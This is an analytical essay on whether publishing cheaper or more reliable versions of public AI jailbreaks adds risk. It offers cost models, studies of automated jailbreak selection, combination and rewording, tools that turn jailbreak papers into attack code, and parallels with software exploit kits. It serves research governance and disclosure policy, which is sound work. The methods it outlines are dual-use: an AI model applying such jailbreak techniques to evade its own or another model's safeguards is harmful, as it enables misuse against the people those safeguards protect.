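# The marginal risk of publishing efficiency improvements to already-public AI attacks

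## What is an efficiency improvement to a public attack?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Researchers regularly publish ways to get around those refusals, usually to test how well they hold. Other researchers then publish versions of the same attacks that cost less to run, succeed more often or require less skill. An efficiency improvement is a change of this kind that exposes no new weakness in the model. Its marginal risk is the expected harm if someone publishes it minus the expected harm if nobody does.

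### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The common kinds, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, are training that teaches the model to refuse and monitoring that catches harmful output before the user sees it. The report comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that attacks models to test them. Developers often combine several safeguards, so if the training fails to make the model refuse, monitoring may still catch the output.

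A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific harmful behaviour. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks, which unlock an entire class. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at AISI, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe because it keeps producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a real project would need. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the non-profit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the blocked help) is above 75% in at least one of five fields of serious harm, which include biological weapons and cyberattacks.

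How long a published jailbreak stays useful depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can update the safeguards for every user at once. In June 2026 it emerged that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

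Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They dispute Google's view that such fixes are long-term work. The faster developers can fix a flaw, the stronger the case for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed time for fixing it.

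No such arrangement can protect an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. The developer cannot patch or recall the copies, so a jailbreak that works on a copy today will still work on it in ten years. However, someone who has a copy may not need a jailbreak. AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from such models, and that users can disable any monitoring.

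### New weaknesses and better attacks

*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay of April 2025, asks researchers to decide whether they are finding a new vulnerability that helps explain how model security fails or building a better attack on a known one. Its typical example of a better attack is a variant that raises the success rate by 5% on models already known to be vulnerable. The essay compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, software flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. It argues that after one paper made the technique famous, the contributions that mattered were fundamentally new ways of exploiting such flaws and new defences against them, and that the field did not need hundreds of papers on further overflows.

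That judgement is about what a paper teaches, which is separate from what it enables. A variant too slight to interest a reviewer can still save an attacker a good deal of work. AISI's tests give some idea of how much. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system. Attacking a system released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the later system also had better safeguards, but an attacker who can use a known weakness still avoids hours of work that someone else has already done.

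Efficiency improvements come in three kinds:

- Cheaper per attempt: an attack that took thousands of queries to the target model now takes dozens.
- More reliable: an attack that used to succeed one time in five now succeeds four times in five.
- Easier to automate or package: work that an expert did by hand now happens inside a program.

One paper can combine all of these. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) used a learning algorithm to find which of 70 already known jailbreaks worked best on a given model. They estimate that trying each of 100 jailbreaks on 1,000 harmful requests takes about 100,000 queries. The algorithm tries only a few jailbreaks per request, so the number of queries grows only with the number of requests. It reached average success rates as high as 97% across 15 open-weight models. Shukla and colleagues also automated the wording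 of the harmful requests, which raised the success rate by up to 26% on average.

### Hard cases

It can be hard to tell a new weakness from a better use of an old one. A workable test is whether fully repairing the weakness behind the public attack would also stop the later version. If so, the later version is an efficiency improvement; otherwise, it exploits another weakness.

An old attack reworded to work against a patched model counts as an efficiency improvement if the patch blocked only the original wording. Timm and colleagues drew most of their techniques from public sources but rewrote the majority of them, because developers patch the exact text of widely circulated attacks. Such a patch is not a full repair, since the same mechanism still works with new wording. The classification holds even if rewording raises the success rate on that model from near zero back to a useful level,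 which in practice can matter as much as a new weakness. A revived attack that exploits a blind spot in the patch itself is classified differently, because that flaw did not exist when the original attack came out.

Combinations of public attacks are harder to classify, because a developer might have fixed each attack separately and still be vulnerable to the two together. Timm and colleagues generated 1,000 random combinations of 67 techniques, had one experienced attacker specify 500 more, and tested both sets on leading models in July 2026. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Neither method produced any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

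Skill made the attacks much more reliable. But the expert's combinations did best in the same fields and on the same models where the random ones already did well (a correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on already visible weak points more effective, rather than finding different weak points. The correlation rests on only ten pairings of model and field, all from the two weakly defended models. This limited evidence suggests that most combinations are efficiency improvements.

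Turning a research method into a push-button program is a clear case of an efficiency improvement, because the program exploits the same weakness with less labour. The conversion itself now takes little effort. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper and writes working attack code, in 28.2 minutes per attack on average. Over 30 attacks, the success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a paper into a reusable package of instructions that a shared program can apply without custom code. Building a package took about 33,000 tokens of language-model processing, equivalent to perhaps 25,000 words. Preparing a single test from the finished package took about 70,000 tokens.

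Someone can also adapt a public attack to a new model. The mechanism is already known, but nobody can safely predict whether it will work on that model. For example, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed comparable or rose. Adapting the attack is at most an efficiency improvement. Announcing that it works on the new model discloses something more, and the importance of that disclosure depends on what the new model can do that older ones could not.

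### Forms of publication

Publishing an improvement can mean anything from explaining it in a paragraph to releasing a finished tool, and these save a reader different amounts of work.

| Form | What it saves the reader | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the idea, with results | The search for a promising approach | Design the method, build it and test it |
| Algorithm | The design work | Write and debug the code, choose the settings |
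| Code | The programming | Install it, connect it to a target, repair it when the target changes |
| Packaged tool | The set-up and most of the judgement | Supply a request and pay for the queries |
| Working prompts | Nearly everything, on the model they were written for | Find replacements once the developer blocks them |

Working prompts save an attacker the most effort, but on a hosted model they are also the first to stop working. A description of the attack saves little effort but stays useful for as long as the mechanism works. On an open-weight model, everything published about the attack stays useful.

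In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) propose deciding whether to release material by asking if it only documents a weakness or significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Their benchmark, produced for the industry consortium MLCommons, reports overall results and broad categories of attack but withholds the prompts, templates, transformation procedures, code and detailed configurations.

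Turning an algorithm into code used to require a programmer, but it has become much easier. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, eight had no official code, and the system built those from the text of the papers alone. The amount of detail in the text still matters a great deal. When Wu and colleagues gave their system passages from the beginning, middle and end of a paper, the resulting attacks succeeded in 61% of planned cases, compared with 33% when it had only the opening. Publishing the full method without the code therefore withholds less than it did a few years ago, though publishing only the general idea is still a real restriction.

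### Marginal risk and its baseline

Any estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline, meaning what attackers could already do without the publication. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which deals with the release of whole models, points out that the baseline can be another course of action, such as offering the model only through a controlled service, instead of the present state of affairs. For an efficiency improvement, the baseline could be the original attack as first published, the best attack now in circulation, or whatever another research group would have published six months later. The choice matters because an improvement that looks large compared with the original attack may be trivial compared with the best current one.

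Baselines also change over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as serious if it had led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak leading to the same discovery today would score zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

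One common position on efficiency improvements is that attackers already have them, or effectively have them. It draws on what *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) calls "counterfactual possession", meaning how much of a paper's content attackers and defenders would each have obtained if it had never been published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to downloadable models, and treats the added risk as minimal when a release only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Applied to attacks, the argument is that the weakness is public, the original method works, and anyone with serious intentions can tune it. This is most convincing where safeguards are weak. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with their toolkit at about $58, and lowering that cost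 further would hardly attract anyone new. But "already cheap and accessible" is a factual claim that people often assume without checking. The 2026 framework concedes that most evaluations of open-weight models fail to measure systematically against a baseline.

Shukla and colleagues argue that how easily a non-expert can use the growing stock of jailbreaks arguably matters most in practice. A long public list is of little help to someone who cannot tell which entries work on a given model, or who cannot phrase a request precisely enough to get a usable answer. Software that handles both problems lets that person use attacks that were previously available to them only in theory. Shukla and colleagues conclude from their results that the worry about non-experts is justified. However, their main experiments test the software against open-weight models, where beginners already had other easy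 options, and the success rates don't measure how many beginners would use the software.

The two positions can each be right about different people, depending on the binding constraint, which is the obstacle that stops a particular attacker now. Someone who gives up because public jailbreaks are too fiddly to get working will benefit from a packaged version. An attacker who already has the model's answers but lacks the materials or laboratory skill to act on them gains nothing from a jailbreak at half the price.

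## How can the added risk of publishing one be calculated?

Whether a cheaper attack changes anything for a particular attacker depends on what that person pays now and what else the harm would cost. A small model makes the comparison explicit. Four numbers describe the attack:

- F is the set-up cost, meaning the money and time it takes to find the attack, get it running and learn to use it. The attacker pays it once.
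- c is the cost of one attempt.
- p is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- n is the number of successful uses the attacker makes of the same set-up.

The expected cost per success is then:

F/n + c/p

The first term spreads the set-up cost over all the uses. The second is the cost of the attempts needed for one success, since an attack that works one time in ten takes ten attempts on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) derive the second term in *Cost-of-Pass* for ordinary language model tasks, where it is the expected cost of one correct answer. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over several exchanges with a model, applies the same ratio to jailbreaks by dividing the average effort by the attack success rate.

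The ratio assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of working, which may not be true. A 10% success rate can mean that every request gets through one time in ten, or that one request in ten always gets through and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who needs an answer to one particular request will probably never get it, however many times they try. *TRACE* averages over a set of requests, so its figure applies to an attacker who would be content with an answer to any of them.

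Timm and colleagues instead estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. An attacker who has found one can keep using it, so these dollar figures belong in F. The estimate also accounts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. An AI model with ten independent weaknesses is cheaper to break than one with a single weakness that appears in ten variants.

### A worked example

Suppose that setting up an attack costs $500, each attempt costs $1 and one attempt in ten succeeds. These figures and those in later examples are illustrative. Someone who needs a single success pays $510 on average, which covers the set-up and ten attempts. One improvement might cut the cost of each attempt from $1 to $0.10. Another might package the attack as a tool, cutting the set-up cost from $500 to $20.

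| Version of the attack | Cost of a single success | Cost per success over 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $510 | $10.05 |
| Attempts ten times cheaper | $501 | $1.05 |
| Packaged tool | $30 | about $10.00 |

Someone who uses the attack once pays almost entirely for set-up, so the packaged tool cuts their bill by 94%, while cheaper attempts save them $9. For someone who uses it 10,000 times, set-up comes to only five cents per success. Cheaper attempts cut that attacker's total bill from about $100,500 to $10,500, while packaging saves $480. Packaging saves more for attackers who use the attack fewer than about 53 times, and cheaper attempts save more for those who use it more often. A paper that reports a tenfold saving therefore has not shown who benefits.

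Raising the success rate lowers c/p, just as cutting the price of an attempt does. Going from one success in five to four in five divides c/p by four. On a hosted model, a higher success rate also helps because failed attempts can get an attacker's account banned. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests measuring the effect of bans in time. Hired testers attack the safeguards without losing their accounts, and the developer adds the time they would have lost to each ban. If c includes the expected cost of a ban, cheaper queries reduce only part of c, while a higher success rate saves on both queries and bans because the attacker needs fewer attempts.

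### The cost of everything else

A jailbreak is seldom all that a harm requires. Let D be the cost, per use, of the rest: materials, equipment, skill, the risk of arrest. An attacker acts if:

expected gain > F/n + c/p + D

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of attackers and defenders in networks, contains a condition of the same form. Attacking is worthwhile only if the benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defence fails, exceeds the cost.

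If D is $50,000, the one-time user's total falls from $50,510 to $50,501 with cheaper attempts and to $50,030 with the packaged tool, a saving of less than 1% in either case. The high-volume attacker saves even less, at $9 per success. Almost nobody will change their mind over such amounts. But if D is only $20, as it might be for a simple fraud, the packaged tool cuts the one-time user's total from $530 to $50.

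*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) analyzes a similar case, an attack on an industrial control system such as a power grid. The attacker first breaks into the office network with ready-made tools, then may need weeks or months to reach the machinery. This second stage is worthwhile only if its expected value, discounted for the delay, exceeds its own cost. That comparison doesn't include the cost of the break-in, so a cheaper break-in gives an intruder no extra reason to continue.

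In the same model, an easy first step can do harm without the second. An intruder can spread ransomware through the office network and leave, and Allodi and Etalle expect attackers with few resources to do something similar. Likewise, an easy jailbreak might not help a person cause the most serious harm they have in mind but still make a lesser one worthwhile. D therefore has to be estimated separately for each harm, because a reassuring estimate for biological weapons does not apply to fraud.

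D can also change. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used incident records and expert interviews to identify the stages of typical cyberattacks that hold attackers up most. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make those stages drastically cheaper. A jailbreak that gives access to such a model lowers D as well as the cost of the blocked answer. An improvement that made no difference when models were weak may then matter a good deal, even if the attack itself is unchanged.

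### From one attacker to many

Marginal misuse is the misuse that an improvement adds across all attackers. It has two parts:

- use by attackers who cross the threshold because of the improvement;
- extra use by attackers who were already across it.

Rodriguez and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI in cyberattacks between "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. In the worked example, packaging mostly adds new attackers, while reducing the resources needed per attempt mostly increases the volume of attacks.

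The number of newcomers depends on how many people would pay the new price but not the old one. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a harm for which D is close to zero, and a packaged tool lowers the price from $510 to $30. If 700 of them would pay no more than $20 and the other 300 would pay at least $1,000, the tool adds no newcomers, because the 300 were already using the attack and the 700 still find it too expensive. If 400 of the 700 would instead pay up to $100, the same tool adds 400 attackers. The paper's technical results would be identical in both cases.

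*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes the people near the threshold, who gain most from a publication, as being in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, where they can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the author releases. An insight helps skilled people who had nearly reached it on their own, while code helps less skilled people, because the most skilled could rebuild it from the paper.

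Clymer and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to calculate yearly risk. They consider novices who attempt a large-scale harm with the help of a hosted model. The risk is the expected number of attempts per year, multiplied by the average probability of success and the damage per success. They calculate the average probability from the time that different novices would invest and a curve that gives the probability of success for each amount of time. Safeguards shift the curve, because a novice must spend extra time evading them to get the same requests answered. The final result is the risk with the model deployed minus the risk without it.

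An efficiency improvement would reduce the time spent on evasion, so running the calculation before and after the improvement would estimate its marginal risk. However, the calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, and a companion simulation assumes that releasing a jailbreak does not change how often people try. Both therefore include the better chance of success for people who would have made an attempt anyway, but omit people who make an attempt because it has become easy. For a packaged tool, the omitted group may be larger.

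The inputs are also hard to obtain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, then estimates how much AI adds. Records of past attacks can show how many people have crossed the threshold, but they contain much less about people who considered an attack and gave up. The number of newcomers depends on this second group. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than no model.

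### Time and defence

Publication adds harm only for the period by which it brings the improvement forward. If attackers would have worked out the same thing six months later, then six months of marginal misuse count and anything after that belongs to the baseline. Defenders also learn from the paper, so the harm they prevent as a result comes off the total:

marginal risk = (marginal misuse per month × harm per use × months brought forward) − harm that defenders prevent because of the publication

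Suppose an improvement attracts 20 newcomers who each misuse a model once a month, and lets two established attackers each go from 1,000 uses a month to 1,100. Marginal misuse is 220 uses a month, or 1,320 over six months. If the paper also leads a developer to a fix that prevents 1,500 uses of similar severity, publication reduces harm. If the fix prevents only 100, publication adds the equivalent of 1,220 harmful uses. A fix that the developer would have made anyway does not count, for the same reason that the attackers' existing misuse is excluded.

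On a hosted model, a repair can end the period early, but whether it does so before much harm occurs depends on how long the harm takes to carry out. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats a model's safeguards. The risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level because novices need a long time to complete an attempt, so a developer who responds within a month would be in time. That result depends on the example settings, and Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

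An open-weight model is never patched against a jailbreak, and the jailbreak can become more useful after publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks. It concludes that a comparison made on the day of release is not enough to predict how much harm will follow. The same applies to a published attack that works on each new model.

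The number of months brought forward depends on who would have made the discovery next. Authors sometimes argue that a rival group was about to publish the same result, which would reduce the period to a few weeks. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* rejects this argument, as well as the related one that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. An author should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group followed the same rule, the rival's paper would not appear either, and the relevant date would be when attackers found the improvement without researchers' help.

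### When small improvements add up

Suppose an attack costs $10,240 per success, and ten successive papers each halve that cost. After the tenth paper, the attack costs $10 per success, a 1,024-fold reduction. The first paper saves an attacker $5,120 per success and the tenth saves $10, so an author who compares the tenth paper with the ninth can truthfully report a minor saving.

A threshold makes each paper's share of the risk harder to calculate. Suppose a large group of people would pay up to $15 for an attack. The first nine papers bring in none of them, because the attack still costs $20 after the ninth, and the tenth brings in all of them. Judged one at a time in order of publication, only the tenth paper did any harm. But all ten were necessary, since leaving out any one of them would have kept the price at $20.

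Now suppose the group would pay up to $100. Seven halvings bring the cost within that limit, so the group could still afford the attack if any one of the ten papers were left out. Each author can correctly say that the attack would have become affordable without their work, even though the ten papers together made it affordable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe a legal parallel. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

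The 1,024-fold figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every saving applies on top of the previous ones. Two papers that eliminate the same wasted queries do not halve the cost twice. D also limits the effect of a series, as it does for one paper. With D at $50,000, the ten papers reduce the total by 17%, from $60,240 to $50,010.

The useful comparison depends on whether the decision covers one paper or the whole series. An author deciding today cannot withdraw the nine earlier papers, so they should compare $20 with $10 and consider how many people would pay an amount in between. A conference or funder sets rules for all ten papers, so it should compare $10,240 with $10. The rule could still be to publish, if D is high or defenders gain enough. In an appendix, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* also considers whether to assess strands of research instead of individual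 papers.

Judging the papers as a series creates a fairness problem. If a field limits how much papers can reduce the cost of an attack in total, researchers who come after the limit is reached have to withhold work no more dangerous than what others have already published. Judging each paper separately avoids this, but reviewers could then approve every step of a change that nobody would have approved as a whole.

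### The marginal-risk test and its critics

The debate over open-weight models ran into the problem of accumulation earlier. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the marginal-risk test to a policy brief called *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. The brief invited people to think about the risk of open models relative to closed models or to existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, turned that advice into a procedure with six steps:

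1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The purpose was to correct the common mistake of showing, for example, that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In early 2024, they judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, partly because once a specially adapted model was available,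 non-experts could make images that had previously required skill. Such a model works like the packaged tool in the worked example.

They also listed limits to the test. It does not compare benefits with risks, it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of, and it does not make the people involved coordinate. Later critics have focused on the lack of coordination and the choice of baseline.

By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by this test. AI companies then applied the idea to their own releases. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a company could relax its safeguards after a rival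 had released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allowed this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announced it, and its safeguards remained stronger than the rival's.

Critics object that a baseline that includes the latest models rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models for comparison could let the overall risk grow exponentially. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use inconsistent baselines,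 and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives lower marks to frameworks that let developers justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the marginal risk test itself, arguing that a developer can make its marginal risk as small as it likes by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies which each add 1% in a month add 10% between them. It also objects on moral grounds that one laboratory's poor biosafety does not excuse another's. One reader replied that the sum is too simple, because several developers may each be enough to cause the same catastrophe. In that reader's example, a third developer raises the chance of disaster from 86.4% to 89.3%, so most of the risk existed before it arrived. The post's author accepted that the original calculation was naive. However, the reply supports the post's wider complaint,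 since the third developer's contribution looks small only because the first two have already made the situation so dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed baseline gives a clear and consistent standard but could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline adapts to circumstances but allows "risk creep". For attack papers, a fixed baseline would also make trivial variants of recent methods look like large advances.

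Even on the moving baseline, a new attack may add risk when an equally good one is already public. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before a company can relax its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. These conditions also apply to jailbreaks. An older attack that few people have heard of, or that takes days to install, is a weak baseline for a well-publicised tool.

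*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use. Researchers who publish attacks could do the same with little extra work by comparing the new attack with both the original attack as first published and the cheapest attack available on the day they publish. In the series of ten papers, the tenth would then report a 1,024-fold reduction in cost as well as the twofold one.

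## What happened when known software exploits became easy to use?

It is hard to observe how many people take up an attack on AI models once it becomes easier to carry out, but software security has a longer record. Since the 1990s, researchers and criminals have turned known vulnerabilities into ready-made tools, and security companies have logged the attacks that followed on millions of computers. These logs are fairly good evidence of which exploits attackers pick up and when, but weaker evidence of what attackers would have done if nobody had published anything.

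### From proof of concept to packaged tool

An exploit is code or a method that uses a software vulnerability. Many start as a proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expected Exploitability* that a proof of concept typically makes the target program crash or hang, and that attackers often cannot use it directly. A weaponised exploit works reliably, and other people can use it with little work.

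Turning a proof of concept into a weaponised exploit makes a known attack more reliable and less laborious without revealing a new flaw in the software. It is therefore the closest parallel in software to an efficiency improvement. The amount of work required varies widely. When Suciu and colleagues tried to predict which vulnerabilities would get a fully working exploit, the existence of a proof of concept was a poor predictor. The complexity of its code was a better one, because a complicated proof of concept usually means that the finished exploit will be complicated too. They gathered public proofs of concept for 21,849 vulnerabilities, while the three exploitation toolkits they checked covered only 2,547.

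One of those toolkits was Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003. Earlier public tools, such as the free program SATAN from 1995, scanned networks for known weaknesses but did not exploit them. Metasploit also supplied the exploits, in a common format that lets a user choose one and run it. It is intended for security testers, but criminals use it too. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that researchers counted the servers from which attackers control infected computers. Metasploit accounted for 1,122 of them and Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing product, for 1,441, together a quarter of the total. The researchers attributed the tools' popularity partly to their graphical interfaces.

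Criminals also built their own packages. An exploit kit is a web server that attacks visitors' browsers and installs whatever malware the customer supplies. Customers rent the kit, and the seller keeps it running and up to date. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) records what was for sale on a prominent Russian criminal forum between 2010 and 2017. Allodi spent about six months building a false identity to get in. The sample contains 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, in 38 packages. Most were standalone exploits, which buyers had to deploy themselves, and six were kits.

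| | Standalone exploit | Exploit kit |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Code, with no delivery service | A running server for a few weeks |
| Median price | $3,000 | $400 |
| Median number of exploits | 1 | 7 |
| Median age of exploits new to the market | 75 days | 294 days |

Sellers usually identified vulnerabilities by their numbers in the public catalogue, so a buyer who paid $3,000 was paying for someone else's work in making a known flaw usable. In one incident, forum administrators blocked a seller who wanted $3,000 for a Windows proof of concept, on the grounds that the code was already public or soon would be. Prices for weaponised exploits ranged from almost nothing to $8,000, and they are a rough measure of what an efficiency improvement is worth to a criminal.

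The ages in the table give some idea of how long it took for attacks that needed an expert to become ready-made tools, a process called commoditisation. Standalone exploits typically appeared two and a half months after disclosure, while exploits that first appeared in a kit took almost ten months. Allodi also found that some standalone exploits later appeared in kits, and suggests that kit sellers picked the most reliable ones. The samples are small, with fewer than 30 exploits in each group. The delays were also shrinking, with the age of exploits new to the market falling by about 30% a year.

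Exploits in cheaper packages were also more likely to be used on a large scale. Of the 78 exploits that had been on the market for at least a year, Allodi found that the antivirus company Symantec had detected 66 in large-scale attacks. Doubling the price of a package was associated with roughly half the odds of large-scale use, after controlling for the seller's identity, the severity of the flaw and the amount of discussion on the forum. Only 12 exploits went undetected, so the estimate is imprecise, and Allodi presents it as a correlation. Sellers might, for instance, charge more for exploits that suit a few careful buyers with particular targets.

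### Public exploit code and the volume of attacks

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit, but those that do tend to get one quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some exploits came out much later. Someone who releases a better exploit several months after disclosure is therefore often improving on code that has been public since the first week.

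*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, a 2021 study by the research firm Cyentia Institute, examines what attackers do once exploit code is public. Kenna Security, which sells a service for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied much of the data. The study advises companies to watch for public exploit code and fix those vulnerabilities first. This advice favors Kenna's business, so the study's inferences deserve close examination, although its counts look straightforward.

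The study covers 59,695 vulnerabilities that entered the public catalogue between 2017 and 2020. Records of when organisations fixed them came from nearly 500 Kenna customers with 13 million machines and other assets between them. Records of attacks came from several sources, including Fortinet, a large maker of network security devices. Cyentia counted any published exploit as exploit code, whether it was a bare proof of concept or fully weaponised. The number of vulnerabilities in each group follows from the percentages in the study:

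| | Attacks recorded | No attacks recorded | Share with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | about 780 | about 3,100 | 20% |
| No public code found | about 1,430 | about 54,400 | 2.6% |

Four in five vulnerabilities with public exploit code had no attacks recorded by the sensors. Nearly two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that attackers used had no known public code. Even so, a vulnerability with public code was about eight times as likely to be attacked as one without.

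The difference in volume was larger. Among vulnerabilities that attackers used at all, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times the exploitation activity, across six times as many organisations. Attackers can use some kinds of flaw without any special code, which could make this comparison unfair. Cyentia therefore repeated the calculation for flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, which are less likely to be usable without such code, and the gap grew to nearly 30 times.

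Attacks also came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the software's maker had released a patch than when it came out afterwards. This figure depends on the length of the study period. An earlier edition of the study, with a shorter history, put the difference at 47 days, and the gap was still widening when the later data ended.

Organisations fixed vulnerabilities more slowly when exploit code was published before the patch. Measured over the first year, they took an average of 63 days, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Security companies were also slower to produce the signatures their products use to recognise attacks. Cyentia suspects that early publication disrupts coordination between whoever found the vulnerability, the software maker and the security companies.

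### Does the code cause the attacks?

This evidence doesn't prove that publication caused the extra attacks. A flaw in a program that millions of people use attracts both researchers, who publish exploits for it, and criminals, who would have attacked it anyway. Cyentia's 15-fold figure is not adjusted for how many people use each program. Looking only at flaws that allow remote control helps, because those flaws are similarly powerful, but one in Windows is still a more attractive target than one in an obscure program.

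The severity of a flaw is probably not the hidden cause. Householder and colleagues found that a higher severity score made a public exploit only slightly more likely, and Cyentia found that attackers paid little attention to the scores. The software's popularity, or some other feature of it, could still be the cause. Cyentia calls the link between published code and attacks "fairly loose" across software makers. Attackers were by far the most likely to use flaws in Adobe's products, even though Drupal and Apple had higher shares of flaws with public code.

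Public code could also make attacks easier to detect. Sensors recognise an attack by its signature, and an engineer with a copy of the exploit can write a better one. Attacks on a flaw with no public code might therefore go unnoticed. Cyentia tested part of this explanation by checking detections on the day a new signature went live. If attacks had already been going on unseen, detections should have jumped that day. About 17% of the vulnerabilities did show an attack on the first day, but those detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded activity. Attacks mostly built up slowly afterwards. This result makes it hard to explain the 98 days as earlier detection. It has less bearing on the 15-fold gap in volume, because an attack is never detected if nobody writes a signature for it.

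Attacks may also have caused some of the publications. Exploit code sometimes becomes public because someone captures a sample from attacks already under way. Such a flaw would still count as one where the code came before the patch and attacks began early. Cases like this could account for some of the 98 days.

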